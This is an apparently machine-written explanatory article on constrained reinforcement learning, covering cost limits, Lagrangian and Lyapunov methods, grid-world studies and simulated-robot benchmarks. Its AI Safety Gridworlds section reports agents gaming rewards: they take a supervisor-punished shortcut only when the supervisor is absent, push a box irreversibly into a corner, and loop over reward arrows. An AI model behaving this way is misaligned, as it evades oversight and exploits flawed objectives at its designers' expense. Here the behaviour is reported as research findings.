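# What simulation experiments establish about safe constrained reinforcement learning

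## Constrained reinforcement learning and how simulated safety is scored

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping a measured harm below a set limit. A delivery robot, for example, might earn a point for each parcel it delivers, while a separate count tracks its collisions. The program is then trained to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping collisions within the limit. Researchers have tested the idea almost entirely in simulation, on small grid-worlds and on simulated robots that roll or walk around an arena. Their definitions of a "safe" result vary between experiments.

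Constrained reinforcement learning takes its basic vocabulary from ordinary reinforcement learning. The learning program is the *agent*, and it acts on an *environment*. At every *environment step* the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An *episode* is one run from a fresh start to a finish or a time limit, and the *return* is the total reward over that run. Training adjusts the policy to favour whatever raised the return, which takes many attempts, some of them bad. Bad attempts harm nobody in a simulator, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that some situations, especially those in which AI systems interact with people, would be too hard to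 simulate well. Training would then have to take place in the real world, where the agent's mistakes do damage.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. In it, the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number at every step, the *cost*, and a *cost limit* $d$. The problem becomes

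$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything random, including the starting position and the policy's own choices. In words: among the policies whose average total cost per episode is at most $d$, find the one with the highest average return. The cost is often just 1 on a step where something unsafe happens and 0 on any other. A CMDP can carry several costs, each with its own limit, though Ray and colleagues fold everything unsafe into one.

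Published versions of the constraint differ in ways that affect how their limits compare. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, defines the constraint on a discounted sum, in which a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. It scores finished policies on the undiscounted sum, averaged over 128 test episodes. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but to only about 2.5 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The definition also requires the limit to hold from every starting state, whereas a policy can meet the limit on average over test episodes while exceeding it from a few starting states.

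A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. Feasibility depends on the environment and the cost function as well as the policy. The expectation is taken over episodes that the policy and the environment produce together, so adding obstacles or reducing friction can push the same policy over the limit. In Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues built, the easier constrained version of the "Goal" task contains one fragile vase, and hitting it incurs no cost. The harder version assigns a cost to touching vases. A policy that hits the vase could therefore be feasible under the easier version's cost function but infeasible under one that penalizes touching the vase, even if the room and the agent's movements are the same.

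### Why a fixed penalty is hard to choose

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward, training the agent on return minus $\lambda$ times cost for some fixed number $\lambda$. Suppose an agent has three options. A fast policy has an average return of 30 and a cost of 60, a careful one has a return of 20 and a cost of 20, and standing still gives 0 for both. The cost limit is 25, so the designer wants the careful policy. That policy scores best only when $\lambda$ is between 0.25 and 1. Below that range the agent goes fast, and above it the agent stands still. The designer can't work out this range from the cost limit alone, because it depends on the returns and costs of the available policies, which nobody knows before training.

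Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right trade-off, so a designer can only find it by running the training. They add that even a well-chosen penalty applies to the final policy and does not constrain behaviour during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best feasible policy unchanged but multiplies the right penalty $\lambda$ by the same constant. With rewards ten times larger, the workable range above becomes 2.5 to 10, and a penalty of 1, the top of the old range, would now produce the fast policy.

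Experiments show the same sensitivity. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. It was 30 in PointGoal but 10 in CarGoal, even though both had the same maximum cost budget of 50. In a simulated power plant, *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found that fixed multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 left constraint violations high, while a version that learned its multipliers had the lowest violation rate of those compared.

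### The Lagrangian method

Learning the multiplier is the core of the *Lagrangian method*, named after a classical technique for optimisation under constraints. The designer states the limit $d$ and lets the training loop find the penalty:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost at every step. For their simpler robots Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes.
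2. Average the total cost per episode over the batch to get an estimate, $\hat J_c$.
3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate.
4. Adjust the policy slightly in the direction that raises return minus $\lambda$ times cost, and go back to step 1.

The penalty grows when the cost is over the limit and shrinks when it is under, though never below zero. Step 4 needs care in practice because a large $\lambda$ causes drastic changes to the policy. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ to keep the step size steady, and they train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost.

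When the multiplier settles, either the cost equals the limit, or $\lambda$ is zero and the cost is below the limit. In the second case the constraint may not be *binding*, meaning that an agent trained on reward alone would have respected it too. On two of the eight tasks at CRAX's easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues found that even PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, ended within the limit. Ending within the limit on those two tasks therefore shows very little about how well a constrained method handles constraints.

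The three-option example also shows how the method can oscillate. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and, unrealistically, that the agent switches at once to whichever option scores best. With $\lambda$ just under 0.25, the agent goes fast, the cost is 60, and the multiplier rises by 0.35. The careful policy then scores best. Its cost is 20, so the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update, and after seven updates the agent goes fast again. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 25, but one batch in eight has a cost more than twice the limit, and the designer ends up with either the fast or the careful policy depending on when training stops.

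Real policies change gradually, and the same tendency shows up in them as cost that oscillates, or overshoots and settles slowly, which Stooke and colleagues saw in most Safety Gym environments. They use control theory to explain that the standard multiplier update reacts only to accumulated error, the running total of how far cost has been from its limit. Their remedy adds terms for the current error and its rate of change. They also point out that the method's convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies during training may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

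Automatic updating of this kind is standard practice, according to *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), but the designer still has to choose the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, a large value for either can leave the agent with low reward, while a smaller one may let it violate the constraint. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, adds that a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one slows convergence. The designer still benefits, because the most important setting, $d$, now has a meaning outside the algorithm.

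### Limits on averages, tails and single steps

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety requirement, including a cap on expected total cost. The expected-cost version is popular largely because it has the same mathematical form as the return, so reward minus a weighted cost is another reward and existing learning methods still work. Sometimes it is also the natural requirement. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay within its battery's charge before it reaches a charging station. Even there, the driver needs the charge to last on every trip, which a cap on average energy use does not guarantee.

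A *chance constraint* caps the probability of a bad episode, such as one whose total cost exceeds a threshold. A *tail-risk constraint* caps the cost of the worst episodes, usually measured by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At a 90% confidence level, CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, recommend chance constraints where there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and CVaR where rare losses could be very large, as in finance. A *state-wise constraint* is stricter than any of these because it must hold at every step, so good behavior at other steps can't make up for a violation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass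 is on a stable surface.

The same policies can rank in opposite orders under these requirements. The table compares three invented policies, each with an average cost of exactly 25 per episode.

| Costs over many episodes | Average cost | Episodes costing more than 25 | Average of the worst tenth | Episodes with any unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode costs 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 | 100% |
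| Half cost 50, half cost 0 | 25 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| One in ten costs 250, the rest 0 | 25 | 10% | 250 | 10% |

All three policies satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25. The steady policy has the lowest tail risk but is the least likely to complete an episode without incident. The policy with rare disasters has the highest tail risk, though it is the most likely to complete an episode without incident. All three violate a state-wise constraint that forbids any unsafe step.

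Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at least 95% of episodes are free of unsafe steps. A limit of 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability is never greater than 1 anyway. Nor does a low probability of an incident imply a low expected cost. The last policy in the table has an incident in only 10% of episodes but still has an average cost of 25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that, for robots, limiting a suitable expected cost can cap the probability of collision, but is not equivalent to constraining that probability directly.

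Wachi and colleagues note that requiring guaranteed safety usually lowers the reward. Such a guarantee may be impossible when the environment has random disturbances, so *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy state-wise constraints with high probability. Guaranteeing safety during training is even harder. According to *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety while the agent learns unless the agent has some prior knowledge of how the environment responds to its actions.

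### Three measures and a limit of 25

With the tasks in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues proposed three measurements that later work still leans on:

- *final return*, the average return per episode at the end of training;
- *final cost*, the average total cost per episode at the end of training, which they compare with the limit;
- *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of environment steps.

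The ranking rule places any agent over the cost limit below every agent within it, whatever their returns. Between two agents within the limit that trained for equally long, one ranks higher if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

Safety Gym defines the costs but lets users set the limit. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 throughout, whether the robot was a simple one that slides about on a plane or a four-legged walker. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and each unsafe step had a cost of 1, so a policy that is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps has an expected cost of 1,000 × 0.025 = 25 and meets the limit. It can do so even if every episode includes an unsafe step. If each step independently had a 2.5% chance of being unsafe, only about one episode in a hundred billion would have no unsafe steps. In practice, unsafe steps come in clumps, as when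 a robot takes several steps to cross a danger zone, so episodes without any should be more common than that.

Tomilin and colleagues kept the figure of 25 in CRAX. In one comparison, they trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "Ant", to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps of a twentieth of a second. The figure of 25 allows the Ant to speed for an average of 1.25 seconds per 50-second episode. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on what speeding would do, which the figure doesn't measure.

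The same arithmetic applies to training, where a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average episode just met the limit. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, so a run at that rate contains 250,000 unsafe steps for a simpler robot and 2.5 million for the four-legged one. They prefer the cost rate to a count of excess cost alone because it includes every unsafe step, whether or not the episode's total exceeded the limit. They also acknowledge that a long run can dilute a very unsafe start, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. If episodes in the fast-and-careful example last 1,000 steps, that run has a cost rate of exactly 0.025, the same as a run whose cost is 25 in every episode. Stooke and colleagues add up only the cost above the limit at each stage of learning. This measure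 separates the two runs but treats an average of 24 unsafe steps per episode as zero.

### What "safe" can mean in a result

When a paper calls a method "safe", the word can mean that the final policy satisfies its constraints, that learning itself was safe, that the policy stays safe when the environment changes, or that the cost captures the harm people care about. A method can meet one of these criteria and fail any of the others.

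Simulation is best suited to testing final feasibility, because an experimenter can run the finished policy as often as needed and average the cost. But a policy that ends up feasible can still have broken the constraint during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained methods on a CRAX task in which a simulated humanoid must keep to a speed limit. All four ended within the limit, but three exceeded it while learning. In Wachi and colleagues' catalogue, some algorithms guarantee safety during training and others only after they converge, but the best-known Lagrangian algorithms for deep networks guarantee neither. Safety during training may be the most important of the four questions for an agent that learns on a physical machine, whereas for one that learns in a simulator and never acts outside it, unsafe learning wastes only computing time.

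The final cost measures safety only in the environment that produced it. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, so a low final cost there reflects some ability to cope with unfamiliar layouts. But the same random generator produces every layout, and the robot and simulated physics never change. The final cost therefore does not directly measure safety with a heavier robot or on a slippery floor, or the effect of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the machine it imitates.

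More simulation cannot settle the question about harm, because the experimenter normally scores the agent with the same cost function that trained it. Any harm missing from that function is also missing from the scores. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem around, since the designer could now get the cost wrong as well as the reward. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will carry over from one task to the next better than a description of the task would. That seems plausible for rules this general, but the costs in the experiments are much cruder. Safety Gym's combined cost is 1 whenever anything unsafe happens, so a robot that grazes one vase gets the same cost as one that hits a vase, a pillar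 and a moving obstacle on the same step.

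## Grid-world experiments, where the best safe policy can be computed

A grid-world is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time, usually up, down, left or right. Some cells are walls, some are hazards, and one is usually a goal. The board is small enough that an experimenter can write down the exact probability of every outcome of every move, and use these probabilities to compute the best feasible policy without any learning. Nobody can do this for a simulated robot, so grid-worlds are the main place where researchers can compare a learner's policy with the best feasible one.

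### The linear program and a two-route example

The computation works with how often the agent does things. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. The return and the cost are then weighted sums of these frequencies, and the CMDP turns into a *linear program*, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

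$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

$$\text{and}\quad \sum_{a} x(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the chance of starting in $s'$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads there. The second line ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Standard software solves such programs. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x(s,a')$ over all actions $a'$.

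Suppose an agent can take a short route, which gives a reward of 10 but crosses a hazard at a cost of 1, or a long route, which gives a reward of 6 at no cost. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.25. If the agent takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6+4p$ and its expected cost is $p$, so the best safe policy has $p=0.25$.

| Share of episodes on the short route | Average return | Average cost | Best policy when |
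|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | the agent must never cross the hazard |
| 25% | 7 | 0.25 | the cost limit is 0.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | there is no constraint |

The optimal policy is randomised, as is normal for a CMDP, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that isn't. No fixed penalty can make the agent prefer the randomised policy. With a penalty below 4 per crossing, the agent always takes the short route, and above 4 it always takes the long one. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes scores 6, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one the designer wants. The randomised policy counts as safe, but it still crosses the hazard in 25% of episodes.

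Knowing the optimum lets experimenters measure an agent's errors. An agent that takes the short route 20% of the time stays within the cost limit but earns 0.2 less return than the optimum. One that takes it 30% of the time earns a return of 7.2, which beats the optimum only because its cost is 0.05 over the limit. Experimenters can also calculate these costs exactly from the transition probabilities, whereas in robot experiments they have to estimate them from test episodes.

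### Lagrangian and Lyapunov methods on a 625-cell grid

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways of solving a CMDP on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal on the far edge. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000. The agent slips to a random neighbouring cell 5% of the time. It can drive over obstacles, but each step on one adds 1 to the constraint cost, which is limited to 5 per trip. Chow and colleagues varied the share of obstacle cells from 0 to 0.5 and averaged each result over 20 trials.

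In Chow and colleagues' planning experiments, the methods had the true transition probabilities, so errors could not come from too little data. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return at most obstacle densities, but its solutions began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. Chow and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. Four other methods, which replace the limit on the whole trip with a stricter condition that is easier to handle, always stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the cautious policy they started from.

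The study's new method borrows the *Lyapunov function* from control theory, using it to give every state a budget for the cost still to come. The budget at the starting state can be no larger than the cost limit. In each state, the agent may use only action probabilities that keep the immediate cost plus the expected budget of the next state within the current budget. If this holds in every state, the expected cost of the whole episode can't exceed the limit. The agent can therefore enforce a constraint on entire episodes by checking one state at a time.

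The method calculates the budgets from a policy that already meets the limit. Each state's budget is that policy's expected remaining cost from the state plus the unused part of the limit. In the two-route example, the starting policy is the long route. Its cost is 0, so the full 0.25 is unused, and the agent may take the short route with a probability of up to 0.25, which happens to be the optimum. On larger problems the budgets may exclude the best policy, and the method's practical versions are not guaranteed to find it.

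One version of the Lyapunov method, safe policy iteration, stayed feasible with a good return at every obstacle density. Another, safe value iteration, also stayed feasible but lost return as the obstacles multiplied. Chow and colleagues then hid the transition probabilities and had neural networks learn the task from either the agent's position or a picture of the map. Once the Lyapunov-based learners had found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian learners often had lower returns and broke the limit more, even with a multiplier chosen by extensive search. These results favor the Lyapunov method, but they are empirical. The method's proof assumes a feasible starting policy and exact calculations, while these learners started from a random policy and approximated everything with networks.

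### Whether the last policy is feasible

A learner's policies can match the best safe policy on average even when none of them matches it individually. If the Lagrangian method oscillates between the two routes, as it did between the fast and careful policies in the previous section, each short-route update raises the multiplier three times as much as a long-route update lowers it, so one policy in four uses the short route. The average cost over training is then 0.25 and the average return is 7, the same as for the best safe policy, but each individual policy has either a cost of 1 or a return of 6.

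Lu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) that the guarantees for methods of this family typically cover only the mixture of all the policies from training. To use the mixture, a designer has to store every policy and draw one at random for deployment, and the constraint holds only on average over the draw. That might be acceptable for a fleet of a thousand robots that each draw their own policy, but it is a poor guarantee for a single robot, which may draw one that violates the constraint. In practice, people normally deploy the final policy instead of the mixture.

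Their demonstration has only two actions. One earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 1 towards a second quantity that must average at least 0.7. The best policy therefore takes the rewarding action 30% of the time. Over 1,000 iterations, the policies of a standard Lagrangian-type method kept oscillating, while those of the new method converged on the optimum.

The new method adds a small bonus for randomness (*entropy*) to the reward, so that the agent's best response to a multiplier changes gradually instead of jumping. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the two-route example, the agent takes the short route exactly a quarter of the time when the multiplier is about 4.11, so training now has a single policy to settle on. The method also pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at every update, which steadies training but leaves a small bias. With a pull of weight 0.0001, the final cost in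 the two-route example would be about 0.0004 over the limit.

Lu and colleagues then tested the method on two grids, one with 21 states and a chasm to avoid, the other with 25 states and two landmines. They compared it with five earlier methods designed to make the final policy good. They tuned each by searching over settings and reported the best setting whose final violation was at most 0.001. Their method converged on both grids without oscillating. Because the tuning selected for a nearly feasible final policy, the experiment is better evidence of how smoothly each method converges and how close it gets to the optimum than of how often an untuned run would end within the limit. The theory extends to policies built on a fixed set of features, but not to the deep networks that control simulated robots.

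### Forbidding every unsafe step

Even a perfect final policy crosses the hazard in a quarter of episodes if the cost limit allows it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) instead studied a state-wise constraint, which forbids the agent from ever entering an unsafe state.

The agent at first treats every cell as safe. As it explores, it records which cells turned out to be unsafe and where each action led. Before each new episode, it works backwards from the unsafe cells to find the *potentially unsafe* states, where every action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. For example, a car going too fast to stop before a wall is already in a potentially unsafe state. The agent then plans for reward using only actions that, on the evidence so far, keep it out of both unsafe and potentially unsafe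 states.

Xiong and colleagues ran their algorithm for 20,000 episodes on a grid with 25 states, against one algorithm that ignores costs and three built for ordinary CMDPs. They could draw three reference lines on the reward plot, corresponding to the returns of 6, 7 and 10 in the two-route table. Their own algorithm approached the lowest line, which is the best reward available without any unsafe step. The CMDP algorithms approached the middle line, which is the best reward available under a limit on expected violation, and their violations became low but did not reach zero. The algorithm that ignores costs approached the highest line. The CMDP algorithms therefore did what they were designed to do, which was to limit expected violations, not eliminate them. In a robot experiment, this result would have been hard to tell apart from a training failure, because nobody would have known where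 the three lines were.

The stricter agent still entered unsafe cells while it was learning where they were, because it had no prior knowledge of the grid. AlwaysSafe (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the agent some of that knowledge in advance. According to the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), it uses a smaller model that represents only the safety aspects of the CMDP. That model restricts exploration, so the agent can learn an optimal policy without violating the constraints. In the two-route example, the designer would only have to tell the agent that the short route crosses a hazard, and the agent could learn the reward for each route itself. The protection depends on the small model being correct. The survey also reports that, in several papers, enforcing safety during learning improved performance when the safety requirement and the task were aligned.

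### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests how ordinary deep reinforcement learning behaves on eight simple safety problems, using environments on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In most of them, the agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Every environment also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers really want. Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, neither of which had any mechanism for obeying a constraint. They trained each for a million steps with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, which raises the averages.

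In the safe-exploration test, the agent is a robot that has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, which is supposed to stay above zero even during learning. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The final return does not reflect these steps, so Leike and colleagues plotted them separately.

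Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, reran the island test with four different layouts, so that the agent could not just memorise a path. They penalised it for entering the water and trained it with and without the distance reading. Without the reading, the agent learned from its early accidents that everything was dangerous. It ended up stepping back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out, and did not reach the goal consistently. Judged only by its number of accidents, this agent might have been rated a success. With the reading, the agent explored more of the island and converged on the best policy.

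In the distributional-shift test, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and is then tested on maps where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, so a quick crossing would have a positive return, but the average return on the changed maps was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Leike and colleagues deliberately trained on a single map, so the test shows how badly a policy can fail without variation in training, but not how much training on many maps would have helped.

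The hidden score is identical to the visible reward in the island and lava tests, but the two differ in the specification tests, where the reward leaves out some harm. In one of these, a box blocks the agent's path to the goal. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, from which it can't be retrieved, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the direct route has a visible return of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the detour scores 43 on both. Both of Leike and colleagues' algorithms learned the direct route, which earns two more points of visible reward.

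Their other specification tests had similar results. In one, taking a shortcut is punished by 30 points only when a supervisor is present, and both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was away. In another, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a racetrack, and both algorithms learned to go back and forth over an arrow without finishing the race.

### Constraints and the specification problem

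A constrained agent would have done no better with the box unless someone had written a cost for pushing it into a corner. With that cost and a limit of zero, the problem is trivial, and the agent takes the detour and loses two points. The hard part is thinking of the cost beforehand, which is why the previous section raised the objection that constraints only move the specification problem. Leike and colleagues call specifying every such safety constraint "both labor-intensive and brittle". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) adds that designers can find it hard to quantify unsafe behaviour, and that a sum of per-step costs may not capture safety at all if the state description leaves something out.

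Ray and colleagues replied that designers can learn costs from human judgements, and that general rules carry over between tasks. The gridworlds give this reply mixed support. Some of their harms are general, such as entering water that breaks the robot. But most of the hidden scores were written for a single environment, and Leike and colleagues warn that they don't necessarily carry over even to other instances of the same problem. For example, a rule about boxes in corners doesn't help in a room without boxes, and the broader rule, to avoid doing things that can't be undone, is much harder to turn into a number. However, the criticism applies at least as strongly to rewards. A separate cost doesn't solve the specification problem, but it is useful because it lets a designer state known harms without choosing a penalty for them.

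Some constraints are hard to specify, so researchers have tried to learn them from people who already respect them. Human drivers, for instance, keep to speeds and distances that depend on traffic, weather and custom, but few could write these down as a cost function. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of such experts. It alternates between training a policy under its current guess at the constraint and adjusting that guess to better separate the experts' behaviour from the policy's.

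The two-route example shows why this is difficult. If an expert always takes the long route although the short one has a reward 4 higher, the short route must violate a constraint. But this conclusion depends on knowing the rewards, because an expert with no constraint would also avoid the short route if its reward were only 5. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the experts' behaviour.

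Nobody knows the true constraints behind real human driving, so recordings of it can't show whether an inferred constraint is correct. Liu and colleagues instead added known constraints to grid-worlds, simulated robots and a highway simulation. They trained artificial experts under those constraints with a Lagrangian method and gave the inference methods only the experts' demonstrations. They scored each method by how often its policy broke the true constraint and how much reward it collected before the first violation. In some of the easier environments, policies trained on inferred constraints outperformed the Lagrangian method that had the true ones. This is encouraging, but the robot constraints were simple bounds on position and the reward was known. The box in the corner is harder because the designer has left out a harm and may have no demonstrations that reveal it.

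### What small grids leave out

Scale is the most obvious gap. Chow and colleagues also tried a grid of 60 by 60 cells, on which the linear program took over 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds, in about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each. Xiong and colleagues kept to 25 states because one of the rival algorithms had to solve a linear program in every episode. Each extra object multiplies the number of states. Adding one movable box to a 625-cell grid raises the number to about 390,000, since the box can be in any cell for each position of the agent. A robot with 20 joints, each recorded at only ten angles, has $10^{20}$ states, not counting its speed or surroundings.

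At that size a policy has to be a neural network, which introduces errors that tables don't have. Changing a table entry affects what the agent does in one cell, but updating a network changes its behaviour in many states at once, including states where it was safe before. The network's estimates of future cost can also be wrong, in which case a Lyapunov budget or a multiplier is adjusted using the wrong number. Chow and colleagues' image-based learners had these problems only in a mild form, on a map of a few hundred cells.

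Grids also have no contact physics. An agent on a grid moves from cell to cell and can stop at any time. A walking robot has momentum, its feet slip or grip depending on friction, and a small error in one step can turn into a fall several steps later. A 5% chance of slipping to a neighbouring cell is a very rough approximation of these dynamics.

Bad results on grids are more informative than good ones. Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such simple environments is unlikely to behave safely in complicated ones, and that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. The Lagrangian method's violations on a fully known grid are a reason to doubt that it would be safe on robots, while the Lyapunov method, which had no violations on the same grid, is worth testing on them.

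## Benchmark comparisons on simulated robots

Nobody can compute the best feasible policy for a simulated robot, so experimenters compare methods with one another. They train every method on the same tasks with the same cost limit, and usually add an unconstrained agent to see how much reward a robot can earn if it ignores safety. Five benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026 do this on a large scale, and their results differ on which method is best.

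### Robots, tasks and obstacles in Safety Gym

Safety Gym has three robots, which differ mainly in how hard they are to control. Point slides on a flat surface, with one motor for turning and another for moving forwards and backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

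Each robot has three tasks. In Goal it travels to a marked circle, which moves to a new place whenever the robot reaches it. In Button it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box into the circle. The robot also gets a small reward for getting closer, so it receives useful feedback long before it first completes a task.

The arenas contain five kinds of things to avoid. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, at a cost. Vases are small blocks that it must not touch, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins move around. The fifth kind is the wrong button in the Button task, which also has a cost if pressed. The robot detects all of these with simulated lidar, in which each sensor responds to only one kind of object, so it doesn't have to tell vases from pillars itself.

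The benchmark combines three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities into 18 constrained environments. Their layouts are random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

### Four ways to enforce a cost limit

The Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty gradually, from one batch of episodes to the next. Four alternatives recur in the benchmarks.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, which tries to keep every update within the limit. CPO extends TRPO, an unconstrained algorithm that confines each update to a *trust region*, meaning that the new policy's action probabilities must stay close to the old ones. At each update, CPO looks for the change in network weights, $\Delta$, that solves

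$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c+b^{\top}\Delta\le d\quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated effects of the weights on return and on cost, $J_c$ is the current policy's cost, and $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit $d$, and the second keeps the update inside the trust region. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CPO then checks the proposed step against its estimates of reward and cost before accepting it.

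CPO can still exceed the cost limit because it relies on a predicted cost. Suppose the cost is 22, the limit is 25, and moving in the most rewarding direction raises the cost by an estimated 2 per unit. CPO then moves at most 1.5 units in that direction. If the true rise is 3 per unit, a full 1.5-unit step brings the cost to 26.5, which is over the limit. The 2017 paper bounds the worst violation that an update can cause. It also derives a stricter update that would guarantee the constraint is met, but its steps are too small to be practical.

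FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), updates the policy in two stages. It first calculates how probable each action should be, ignoring the network. Actions expected to bring more reward than average become more probable, actions expected to bring more cost become less probable, and a learned multiplier sets the balance. FOCOPS then trains the network to match those probabilities as closely as possible. This requires only ordinary gradients, whereas CPO has to invert a very large matrix.

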